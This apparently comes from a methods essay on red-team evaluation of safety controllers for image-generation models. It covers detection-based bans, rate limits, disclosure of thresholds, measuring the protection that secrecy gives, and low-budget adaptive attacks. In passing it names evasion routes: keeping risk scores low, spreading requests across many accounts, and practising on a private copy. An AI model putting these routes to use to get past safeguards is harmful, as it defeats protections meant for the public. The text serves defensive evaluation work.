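Bans also depend on detection. A controller that only corrects pictures doesn't block anything, so the company would need another way to recognize suspicious requests. An attacker who keeps the risk score low won't trigger a ban based on that score, and bans don't stop an attacker from practicing on a private copy of the system. A rate limit still restricts how many requests each account can make, but an attacker can get around it by using many accounts.

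### How much to disclose

Publishing a controller's thresholds and code helps attackers immediately, while a fix may take weeks. But keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the design. When OpenAI released some safety classifiers openly, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that sharing how defenses work may hurt in the short term but leads to stronger defenses in the long term. He also noted that OpenAI had other safeguards if the classifiers failed.

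The dispute is mostly about what to tell the public, because evaluators can get full access under confidentiality agreements. RUSI, a British defense research institute, argues in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns should not hinder such evaluations. AISI suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outside reviewers and publishing a version that may leave out sensitive details. Even the published version should give the claim, the attacker's access and budget, the baseline result and the false positive rate, because readers can't interpret an ASR without these details and none of them reveals how to evade the controller.

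A company that relies on keeping its design secret can measure how much protection secrecy provides. Suppose a team that knows the design succeeds on 45% of requests, while a second team with the same skills and budget but no knowledge of the design succeeds on 36%. Secrecy then provides about 9 percentage points of protection, which the company would lose if the design leaked.

### What a small team can afford

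A university group can't pay for bounties, several expert teams and months of testing. If every step were required before publication, many useful ideas would never appear. But an adaptive test of a small system doesn't need a large budget. The two attacks in the invented case require at most 80,000 pictures. At the speeds reported for SAFREE with and without DSC, that would take less than five days on one machine, although gradient attacks would take longer. Croce and colleagues ran one of their tests on a single graphics processor by handling 50 pictures at a time instead of 512, though they acknowledged that this may have weakened the defense.

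A small team can also make a narrower claim and help others test the rest. Croce and colleagues had to rebuild one of the nine defenses because its developers had published no code, and they had to guess missing settings for another. Releasing the code, thresholds and attack logs takes little work by comparison. For open research systems, the benefit to other evaluators usually outweighs the risk of helping attackers, because few people rely on these systems for protection.

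A small team should keep three steps: an attack designed for its own defense, a check of that attack's strength, and an equally strong attack on the baseline. Without the baseline attack, the team can still report how often attackers beat the whole system, but it can't credit the controller with any of the protection.
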